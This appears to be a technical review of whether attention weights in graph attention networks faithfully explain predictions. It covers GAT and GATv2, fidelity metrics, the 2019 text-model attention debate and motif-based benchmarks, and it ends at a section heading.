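# Attention weights and their uncertainty as explanations of graph neural network decisions

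## What graph attention computes and what an explanation must show

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Graph attention networks are GNNs that compute a number for each edge, called an attention weight, and use it to scale the information passed along that edge. The weights are easy to extract and draw, so researchers often present them as showing what the model relied on. Some newer models also compute a variance for each weight, which researchers present as further explanation. Whether either number explains a prediction depends on how the network uses it and on what we require of an explanation.

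### Graphs, features and messages

Each node starts with a vector of numbers, its features. Cora, a citation dataset used in many GNN studies, has 2,708 documents, 5,429 citations between them and 1,433 features per document that record the words in it. A GNN layer updates each node's vector using its neighbours. The layer takes a vector, called a message, from each neighbour, combines the messages in a way that ignores their order, usually a sum or an average, and uses the result to update the node's own vector. All nodes share the same learned parameters. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes how, after k such rounds, a node's vector carries information from up to k edges away.

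Two common tasks are node classification, where the model labels single nodes (for instance, the topic of a paper), and graph classification, where it labels a whole graph (for instance, whether a molecule causes mutations). *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest method for each. For a node, a linear map turns its final vector into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a graph, the model first adds up the final vectors of all nodes (the readout), then applies the same two steps to the sum.

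GNNs differ in how they set the coefficient that weights each message. The widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) fixes these coefficients in advance from the number of neighbours each node has, while attention learns them from the features.

### The attention layer, step by step

The standard layer comes from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, and goes by the name GAT. To update node i, it first multiplies every node's vector h by one learned matrix W. The product W hⱼ is the message that neighbour j will send. The layer then scores each neighbour:

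eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a · (W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ) )

Here ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and a is a learned vector that reduces the joined pair to a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1 over the neighbourhood, which includes node i itself:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Last comes the weighted sum, followed by a nonlinear function σ:

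hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ )

A layer usually runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own W and a. Hidden layers concatenate their heads' outputs, and the output layer averages its own.

The GAT that Veličković and colleagues trained on Cora has two layers, with eight attention heads in the first and one in the second. Each citation therefore has nine attention weights in each direction, eighteen in all, so drawing it as one line requires choosing how to combine them. Veličković and colleagues made each line's thickness equal to the sum of its first-layer weights over all heads and both directions. They thought that studying the weights might help interpretability, but left interpreting them to future work that would need knowledge of the dataset.

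*Graph Attention Networks* showed that learned weights help the model. On a dataset of protein interactions, GAT reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.973, against 0.934 for the same architecture with every neighbour weighted equally. These scores measure performance over a whole test set, so they don't show which edges mattered for any one prediction.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

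Node i receives the message from each neighbour j multiplied by the attention weight on that edge. Suppose a node has three neighbours with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their messages are the single numbers 0, 1 and 10. The first neighbour contributes 0.7 × 0 = 0, the second 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the third 0.1 × 10 = 1. A drawing of the weights would show the first edge as the thickest, even though that neighbour contributes nothing.

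A trained GAT can produce this pattern because a zero message contributes zero to its own score, which is the highest contribution if the other neighbours' contributions are negative.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that a large attention weight can be offset by a short vector in text models, where the arithmetic is the same. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the language model BERT and compared each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. Separator markers between passages received very large weights, but their vectors were short enough to largely cancel the effect. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. How often this happens in trained graph networks has to be measured separately. The length of the weighted message doesn't fully measure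 its influence either, because two long messages can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may ignore the direction in which a message points.

The softmax makes the weights in a neighbourhood sum to 1, so the thick edge with the zero message takes up 0.7 of the total and leaves 0.3 for the other two. Removing that edge and recomputing the softmax raises the other weights to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the node's sum from 1.2 to 4. The edge carries no message, but its presence lowers the sum considerably, so whether it "contributed" depends on whether the word refers to the message or to the effect on the sum.

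Weights are also hard to compare between nodes because each node divides a fixed total among its neighbours. In one protein dataset from the Open Graph Benchmark, nodes have 597 neighbours on average, so an even split gives each neighbour a weight of about 0.0017. In a collaboration dataset from the same benchmark, the average is 8.2 neighbours and the even split is about 0.12. A weight of 0.05 is therefore about 30 times the even split in the protein dataset but less than half of it in the collaboration dataset.

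### The same ranking for every node

One would expect attention to depend on who is asking: two papers that cite the same pair of sources might find different ones useful. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a GAT head cannot express this. The proof takes a few lines. Cut the vector a into two halves, a₁ and a₂, so that the score becomes

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( tᵢ + sⱼ ), with tᵢ = a₁ · W hᵢ and sⱼ = a₂ · W hⱼ

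The term tᵢ depends only on the node being updated, so it is the same for all its neighbours, while sⱼ depends only on the neighbour and is the same whichever node is being updated. LeakyReLU and the exponential in the softmax are both increasing functions, and dividing by a common total preserves the order. Among the neighbours of any node, one with a larger s therefore gets a larger weight.

The receiving node can change only how unequal its neighbours' weights are. Take two neighbours with s = 2 and s = 1. If t = 0, the scores are 2 and 1, and the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If t = −5, the sums are −3 and −4, LeakyReLU shrinks them to −0.6 and −0.8, and the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. No value of t reverses their order. When all the sums in a neighbourhood are positive, t cancels out of the softmax, so the receiving node affects the weights only by determining which neighbours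 are included.

The theorem holds for each head separately. Heads can differ in their rankings, so their average can order two neighbours differently for different nodes, even though no single head does.

Brody and colleagues built a small task to expose the limit. Each graph has "key" nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and "query" nodes, which carry only a letter. The model must give each query the number of the key with the same letter, so every query needs a different neighbour. A GAT with one head failed to fit even the training data. With eight heads it fitted them but did poorly on new graphs.

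Their repair, GATv2, changes the order of operations in the score:

eᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU( W (hᵢ ‖ hⱼ) )

W now mixes the features of the two nodes, LeakyReLU is applied to each entry of the mixture separately, and the vector a then reduces the result to one number. A toy case shows why this is enough. Suppose each node has a single feature and W produces a mixture with two entries, hᵢ − hⱼ and hⱼ − hᵢ. With a = (−1, −1), the score is −0.8 × |hᵢ − hⱼ|, which is highest for the neighbour whose feature is closest to hᵢ. A node with feature 1 therefore gives its highest scores to neighbours near 1, and a node with feature 5 to neighbours near 5. GATv2 solved the lookup task perfectly with one head, on both training and test graphs.

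In a picture of a GAT head's weights, a strong edge from j to i reflects a general score that the layer has given to j. It does not show that the model found this particular connection important, because the ranking contains no information about the connection. The model may still perform well. Brody and colleagues regard GAT as sufficient where some nodes are influential for all the others, and Veličković has agreed that the citation datasets of 2017 may have been like that. GATv2 weights can depend on the pair, so a strong edge could mean that i relied on j in particular. In both models, a node's weight can still differ from its contribution.

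### Attention weights and edge gates

Some papers use "attention" for what is better called an edge gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that keeps or drops an edge before the model makes its prediction. Unlike attention weights, a node's gates do not have to sum to a fixed total, so a model can keep all of the node's edges or none of them. A gate also usually applies to an edge once for the whole network, whereas attention weights differ by layer and head. Gates are common in self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph, predict from it and return it as the explanation. Post-hoc explainers, which are separate methods applied to an already trained model, often fit a similar mask to one prediction at a time.

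When a network uses both devices, the position of the gate matters. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish a gate that acts before the attention softmax from one that multiplies the message after it. Closing the first removes the edge from the softmax, so the other weights rise, while closing the second removes the message and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, closing a gate on the first edge changes the sum from 1.2 to 4 if the gate acts before the softmax and leaves it at 1.2 if the gate acts after.

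A gate at exactly zero supports a stronger claim than a small attention weight, because the predicting part of the model never receives that edge. A gate between zero and one has the same weakness as an attention weight, because its value does not indicate the size of what it multiplies.

### Faithful, plausible, sufficient, necessary

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that evaluations often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In graph research, plausibility tests usually compare the explanation with a known correct answer, such as a pattern planted in an artificial graph or a chemical group that experts consider responsible for toxicity.

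An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. If a model recognises toxic molecules by some accidental feature of the dataset, an explanation that highlights the toxic group is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They conclude that neither human ratings nor human-made labels can measure faithfulness, since both record what people think the model ought to do. They also hold models described as "inherently interpretable" to the same standard, a description applied to attention until a dispute over text models began in 2019. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation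 short enough to be useful leaves something out.

Stability is a separate property. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly or when the same model is trained again. An explanation that highlights the same edge whatever the model does is perfectly stable but gives no information about the model.

Tests of faithfulness mostly work by intervention, and they come in two forms. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction holds when everything outside it is changed or removed. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself is changed or removed. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ties sufficiency to a factual condition (with these edges, the prediction follows) and necessity to a counterfactual one (without them, it would not have). The usual scores are simple differences. Write P for the probability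 that the model gives to a class. In the notation of Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, the two scores are averages over many graphs of

Fid₊ = P(whole graph) − P(graph without the explanation)

Fid₋ = P(whole graph) − P(explanation alone)

A large Fid₊ indicates necessity, and a Fid₋ near zero indicates sufficiency.

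A subgraph can be sufficient without being necessary whenever the graph holds redundant evidence. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and the model needs only one of them to predict toxicity, each group is sufficient but not necessary, because the other remains when it is removed. Only the two together are both sufficient and necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) similarly contrasts a minimal subgraph that is enough to tell the classes apart with a faithful explanation, which has to include all possible causes of the prediction. It combines the degrees of sufficiency and necessity by their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

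A self-explainable model's explanation can be insufficient even if the model predicts only from the part of the graph it selects. If the selection step reads the whole graph, a change outside the explanation can alter the selection, and with it the prediction. *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (2024) measures only necessity, arguing that sufficiency is guaranteed because its model predicts only from the connection patterns it has selected. That argument covers only the prediction step.

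### When the test itself is unfamiliar to the model

Removing edges creates a graph that the model was not trained on. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the accepted explanation for a positive label is the nitro group, NO₂. As Zheng and colleagues point out, this explanation has two edges, while the training graphs are whole molecules. If the model fails to classify the fragment as mutagenic, the score is the same whether the fragment was irrelevant to the original prediction or the model cannot handle a graph of two edges.

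*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports an example of this. It compares the internal vectors that a trained GNN computes for MUTAG molecules with those it computes for the explanatory fragments of toxic ones. The fragments lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the model classified them as non-toxic although they were valid toxic fragments. On five of six datasets, deleting edges also gave a different top-three ranking of explanation methods than setting their weights to zero.

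Their remedy is to remove the top-ranked edges from all the graphs, fine-tune the model on the reduced graphs and measure how far accuracy falls. The reduced graphs then no longer differ from the data the model was trained on. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the test measures how much information the removed edges held for a model that has been fine-tuned without them. An edge that the original model relied on heavily can look unimportant if other edges carry the same information.

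Removing an edge from an attention network can also mean two things: deleting the edge, so that the remaining weights are recomputed, or silencing its message and leaving those weights unchanged. Di Mauro and colleagues built two rankings of edges for each trained model, one from gates placed before the weights are normalised, which matches deletion, and one from gates placed after, which matches silencing. They then removed the top-ranked edges in both ways. They could draw conclusions for eleven combinations of dataset and model, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. In nine of the eleven, each ranking produced the larger change in the model's output under its matching kind of removal. A GNN that adds up its messages, with no weights to recompute, gave the same output either way, as their theory predicts.

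They do not endorse either kind of removal. Deletion can produce chemically impossible molecules. Silencing keeps the graph intact but can put the network into internal states that never arose in training. The problem with silencing may be milder for models trained with the original GAT recipe for citation data, which randomly sets 60% of the attention weights to zero at each training step. A deletion score for an attention network is hard to interpret unless the study states which kind of removal it used.

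### Two kinds of uncertainty

The meaning of a variance beside an attention weight depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, and a better model cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and better modelling can reduce it. It covers the choice of architecture, randomness in training, and test graphs that differ from the training graphs.

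A common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and compare their predictions. Suppose two models both give a molecule a 50% chance of being toxic. Each prediction is uncertain and the two match, so the uncertainty is attributed to the data and is aleatoric. If one model instead predicts 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because each prediction is certain and the two conflict. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

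These definitions concern predictions, but an attention weight is an intermediate quantity, and either can be uncertain when the other is not. Suppose two neighbours send the messages (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the rest of the network uses only the first number. One training run might learn weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.9. The weights differ greatly, but the prediction is the same because the first number of the weighted sum is 4 in both runs. Conversely, a network that weights all neighbours equally has no variance in its weights, but its predictions can still be very uncertain.

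## The 2019 dispute over attention in text models

The best-known experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions come from text classification. The models in these experiments compute a vector for each word, use an attention layer to take a weighted average of the vectors, and predict a label from the result. Researchers often shaded each word by its weight and presented the shading as an explanation of the prediction. In 2019, three papers disagreed about whether this was justified.

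### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights give different predictions. Both should hold if attention explains predictions. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge notes and question-answering tasks. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word can contain information from the whole text.

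They compared attention with two other measures. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on the order of about 70% of word pairs. For the BiLSTM, attention's average τ ranged across datasets and classes from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out importance.

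Agreement was much higher, with a τ of 0.48 to 0.84 for gradients, when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Part of this increase comes from the way gradients are calculated. If each vector depends on only one word and the weights stay fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the sensitivity of its vector, so the weight appears on both sides of the comparison. Leave-one-out importance does not include the weight as a factor in this way, and its agreement with attention was also higher with the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the low agreement because its vector for "waste" may contain information from any other word, so a large weight on that vector is not necessarily a large weight on the word.

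They then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006, and a different set of weights, which emphasised "was", gave essentially the same prediction. For every text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. Many texts came close to the maximum. The clearest exception was the notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving weight off them did change the prediction.

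### Removing weights instead of moving them

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how much information those vectors contain about other words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, which is equivalent to masking the chosen vectors before the softmax. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

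Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But in their main recurrent model, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because the layer they tested assigns weights to whole sentences, and most documents have ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy probably explains some of it, since several sentences may each be enough to reveal the topic, just as either of the two nitro groups in a toxic molecule may be enough to reveal its toxicity.

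To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models with no encoder, where each vector represents a single word, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Of the three papers, theirs provides the most direct evidence because they intervened on the model they were explaining and measured the effect.

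### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. They argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on the definition. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account, a second account does not discredit the first, and plausibility should be tested by asking people. If it has to identify the words responsible for the prediction, it is reasonable to ask whether very different weights could have produced the same output, but those weights have to come from a model that could really produce them.

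Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for each text, after the model had computed them. The trained model computes its weights from parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and there may be no setting of those parameters that produces the altered weights across a whole dataset. Jain and Wallace note that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

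The other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may offer an explanation without offering the only one. Alternative weights are easy to find. For a yes-or-no label, the final layer in effect reduces each word's vector to one number, and the prediction depends only on the weighted sum of these numbers. If three words have the numbers 3, 3 and −1, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give 2.6. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and alternatives are to be expected because its 179 weights only have to add up to 1 and give the right weighted sum.

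Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTMs on the yes-or-no classification tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained the same model with all attention weights equal. If this version performs as well as the original, the learned weights contribute little and are a poor candidate for an explanation. On two news datasets the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both datasets from the later tests. On the diabetes dataset it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

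Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. On short sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), the weights stayed similar. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between seeds, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. The test does not measure whether attention weights are faithful explanations.

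Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them, unchanged, in a small network that processes each word separately. The small network performed better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself.

**Adversarial training.** They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method has to use one set of parameters for all texts. It succeeded to a considerable degree. On the longer film reviews (IMDb), the second model had an F1 score of 0.906, and its attention differed from the original by 0.405 on the scale that ends at 0.69. However, the text-by-text search produced larger differences for a similar loss of accuracy. When the small network used the adversarial attention weights, it did badly on every dataset except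 anaemia.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Small network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Small network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Small network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Small network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

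The frozen-weight results show that attention learns which words matter for the task, but not that the BiLSTM's prediction depended on those words. If a person underlined the important words in each review, the underlining might help the small network just as much while revealing nothing about the BiLSTM.

Adversarial training has a different limitation, which is that it produces a second model. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and if they do, each one's attention could be faithful to its own model. Adversarial training does establish that the predictions alone do not determine the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their results should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation, so the two sides disagreed less about faithfulness than the titles of their papers suggest.

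### Why not use a saliency method?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. Most papers in the dispute were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed to measure this. Some multiply each input by its gradient, some pass the prediction score backwards through the network layer by layer, and others delete inputs and record the effect. They typically cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Attention weights take less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one backward pass and a line of code.

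Their paper makes an argument without new experiments, and they acknowledge that saliency methods can be unreliable too. They also say that attention can serve other goals, such as helping a person do a task faster, and that its role inside a network is worth studying for its own sake.

Later measurements support the criticism of attention better than they support the proposed replacement. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks whether explanations get the direction of an effect right. The test removes or masks the input with the largest weight and measures the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the weight is positive but confidence rises, the input was working against the prediction, and the explanation counts as a violation. Attention is prone to such violations because its weights are never negative.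 In a restaurant review that praises the service and calls the food garbage, it can only mark both phrases as supporting the prediction.

Across models with a single attention mechanism, raw attention failed in 31% of cases and random weights in 43%. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, cut failures to 7%. In two transformers that answer questions about images, raw attention failed in 45% of cases, compared with 47% for random weights. Input multiplied by gradient, a standard saliency method, failed in 50%. The best method for these transformers combined attention with gradients across all layers and failed in 21%. Adding layers to simpler models also increased failures for almost every method. Replacing attention with a saliency method therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation, especially in a deep network.

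The violation test is consistent with a weaker reading of attention, in which a large weight means a large influence in either direction. In the models with a single attention mechanism, removing the inputs with the largest weights lowered confidence by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.060 for random inputs. The weights gave some information about the size of an input's influence, but a reader who takes a heavily weighted edge or word as evidence for the prediction will often be wrong.

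### A study of trust that did not test attention weights

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied a model's users rather than the model itself. They divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them the predictions of an image classifier for birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, each from a different method. The participants then judged which images the classifier would get right. The five groups that saw heat maps of important image regions did no better than the group that saw no explanation. People who saw explanations based on concepts, or on what would have changed the prediction, did significantly better.

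The title is misleading because the heat maps came from saliency methods, not learned attention weights. The methods were applied to VGG-16, a convolutional network without an attention layer of the kind in dispute. Two of them, layer-wise relevance propagation and a gradient method, belong to the families that Bastings and Filippova recommend over attention. The study is evidence that heat maps may not help people predict a model's mistakes, but it provides no evidence on whether attention is faithful. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), a paper on interpretable GNNs, cites it in the attention debate but notes that it did not test faithfulness.

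### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers studying language models have mostly stopped trying to judge whether attention as a whole explains a model's decisions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a shift from inspecting attention patterns to switching off individual heads and measuring the effect. Researchers who did this to BERT's 144 heads found that most contributed little on their own. The weights of such a head could look meaningful and still have almost no effect on the output.

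Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned one coefficient per attention head, chosen so that the weighted total of attention predicts what happens when parts of the input are removed. The usual shortcut, averaging attention over all heads, works for some language models and very badly for others. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. On new examples the method needed no removals and performed about as well as methods that remove parts of every input many times, even for a model where the plain average did poorly. This is good evidence that attention contains usable information about which parts of the input are necessary, but that information had to be calibrated against removals first.

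Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, corrected the weights by calculation instead. Their score multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, divided by the length of the layer's output, and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The scores add up to 1, and a negative score means that the vector points against the output. In the earlier example with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and messages 0, 1 and 10, the scores are 0, 0.17 and 0.83. In tests that removed inputs in ranked order from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score gave the most faithful ranking and raw attention the least faithful. However, the sign refers only to the output of one layer, so a positive score does not mean that the input supports the final prediction.

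In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that small language models give to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%, and found little or no benefit. However, they confirmed the increase only over short distances and measured its effect over longer ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about attention in general.

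The 2019 arguments also appear in later applied work. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the point about existence and exclusivity to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case. It then removes the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the predictions change, which is a better defence than repeating the point.

### Which arguments carry over to graphs

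Graph papers often cite the text experiments but draw different conclusions from them. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) reports a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions, while *Concept Graph Convolutions* treats the question as still debated. Some of the arguments about text apply directly to graphs, and others depend on features of text that graphs lack.

The objection about direction carries over in full: a thick edge may come from a neighbour that lowers the probability of the predicted class.

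The problem of mixed vectors also affects GATs, but only from the second layer on. In the first layer, each message comes from one node's own features, much like in the text models without an encoder, where attention did best. In the second layer, the message from node j also contains information from j's neighbours. If edges run both ways, these neighbours include the receiving node i, so i gets back some of its own information. The number of layers limits how far information spreads. The text results therefore suggest that mixing should be less of a problem in a shallow GNN than in a BiLSTM, but only experiments on graphs can confirm this.

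The argument from alternative weights is weaker for nodes with few neighbours. A document in Cora has about four neighbours on average, so each head has five weights, including one for the node itself. If each message has at least four numbers, usually only one set of weights gives a particular weighted sum. A protein with 597 neighbours allows far more alternatives. But even on Cora, later layers may remove some of the differences between weighted sums, and someone searching for alternatives could change several heads and layers at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection would then apply again, because a trained GAT might never produce the altered weights.

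Equal weights turn a text model's attention layer into a plain average over all words, but a GNN with equal weights still averages only over connected nodes, so it keeps the information in the graph's structure. If a GAT performs just as well with equal weights, its learned weights are a poor explanation, but the edges themselves may still be essential. On the protein interaction data, attention passes this test because learned weights improved GAT's F1 score, although the score with equal weights was already high.

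Removal tests need the most care. When Serrano and Smith zeroed a weight in the last attention layer, its vector no longer reached the classifier directly. In a two-layer GAT, zeroing the second-layer weight from j to i leaves the same edge active in the first layer, and what i received from j there can still reach the prediction through i's weight on itself. An edge between j and a third node can also affect the prediction for i, although its weight isn't among i's own.

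Gradients are a doubtful standard for checking attention weights. *ATEX-CF* (2026) reports that CF-GNNExplainer, a post-hoc explainer that learns a mask over edges, becomes unstable on GAT, and attributes this to the softmax, which multiplies the gradient reaching an edge's mask by α(1 − α), where α is the attention weight. This factor is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.0017 for an even share among 597 neighbours. An edge with a small weight therefore tends to get a small gradient whatever its real effect, so attention weights and gradients partly agree because of how the gradient is computed. Removing the edge from every layer and measuring the change in the output avoids this problem.

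## Averaged graph attention tested as an explanation

Graph researchers began testing attention in 2019, the year of the dispute over attention in text models. Unlike the text researchers, they usually planted a known pattern in an artificial graph, trained a model on it, and checked whether the edges with the most attention belonged to the pattern.

### From many weights to one score per edge

This check requires one score per edge, but a GAT gives each edge many weights, so researchers had to combine them. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) averaged the weights over all layers because no single layer is the obvious choice, and later studies did the same. In a graph with cycles, a direct neighbour can also be a neighbour at two steps, so its information can arrive by different routes in different layers.

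The average can include weights that have no effect on the prediction. Take a GAT with two layers and one head, a node i, its neighbour j, and a node k connected only to j. Suppose the edge from k to j has a weight of 0.1 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second, so its averaged attention is 0.5. The second-layer weight changes only j's final vector, which i never receives, so only the first-layer weight affects i's prediction. Both weights affect j's prediction, yet the averaged attention is the same 0.5.

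Ying and colleagues similarly objected that the attention values are the same whichever node's prediction is being explained, even though an edge can be essential for one node's label and irrelevant for another's. This matters less in graph classification, where each graph has only one prediction. Averaging also ignores the order of the layers. Information from k must cross two edges to reach i, which is a reason to multiply the weights along the path, as the later method GATT does.

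### The planted-motif tests

Ying and colleagues used averaged attention as a baseline for their own post-hoc explainer, GNNExplainer. It looks for a small subgraph G_S that shares as much information as possible with the model's prediction Y:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer multiplies each edge by a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values by gradient descent to make the predicted class as probable as possible. Penalties keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1. The method searches for a subgraph that is sufficient for the prediction, but its objective does not test whether the subgraph is also necessary.

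The tests used four artificial datasets, each with a small pattern, or motif, attached many times to a larger base graph. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and adds some random edges as noise. The model must classify each node as being at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. BA-Community joins two such graphs and gives the nodes features that depend on which graph they belong to. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node cycles and three-by-three grids, respectively, to a binary tree, and the model must predict whether a node is in a motif.

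Ying and colleagues treated the motif's edges as the correct explanation and measured how well each method ranked them above other edges. The gradient baseline scores each edge by the gradient of the model's loss.

| AUROC for motif edges | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.667 |
| Gradient | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.612 |
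| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

Attention was worse than GNNExplainer on every dataset but always better than guessing. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer improved on the gradient by 43%, which is the figure the paper highlights, and on attention by 31%.

The comparison is flawed because the methods did not explain the same model. GNNExplainer and the gradient explained one GNN, while the attention weights came from a GAT trained separately. A low score for attention could mean that the weights misrepresent the GAT, or that the GAT relied less on the motif.

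*DEGREE* (2023) explains a GAT differently, by splitting the vectors in each layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of nodes and a part that comes from the rest, then following both parts to the output. For GATs, this method scored 0.990 on BA-Shapes and 0.935 on Tree-Grid, which suggests that a GAT can rely on the motif more than its averaged attention indicates. However, the attention scores in *DEGREE* match those from 2019 to three decimal places on all four datasets. They were probably copied, in which case they describe a different GAT from the one the new method explained.

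### PGExplainer and the reruns

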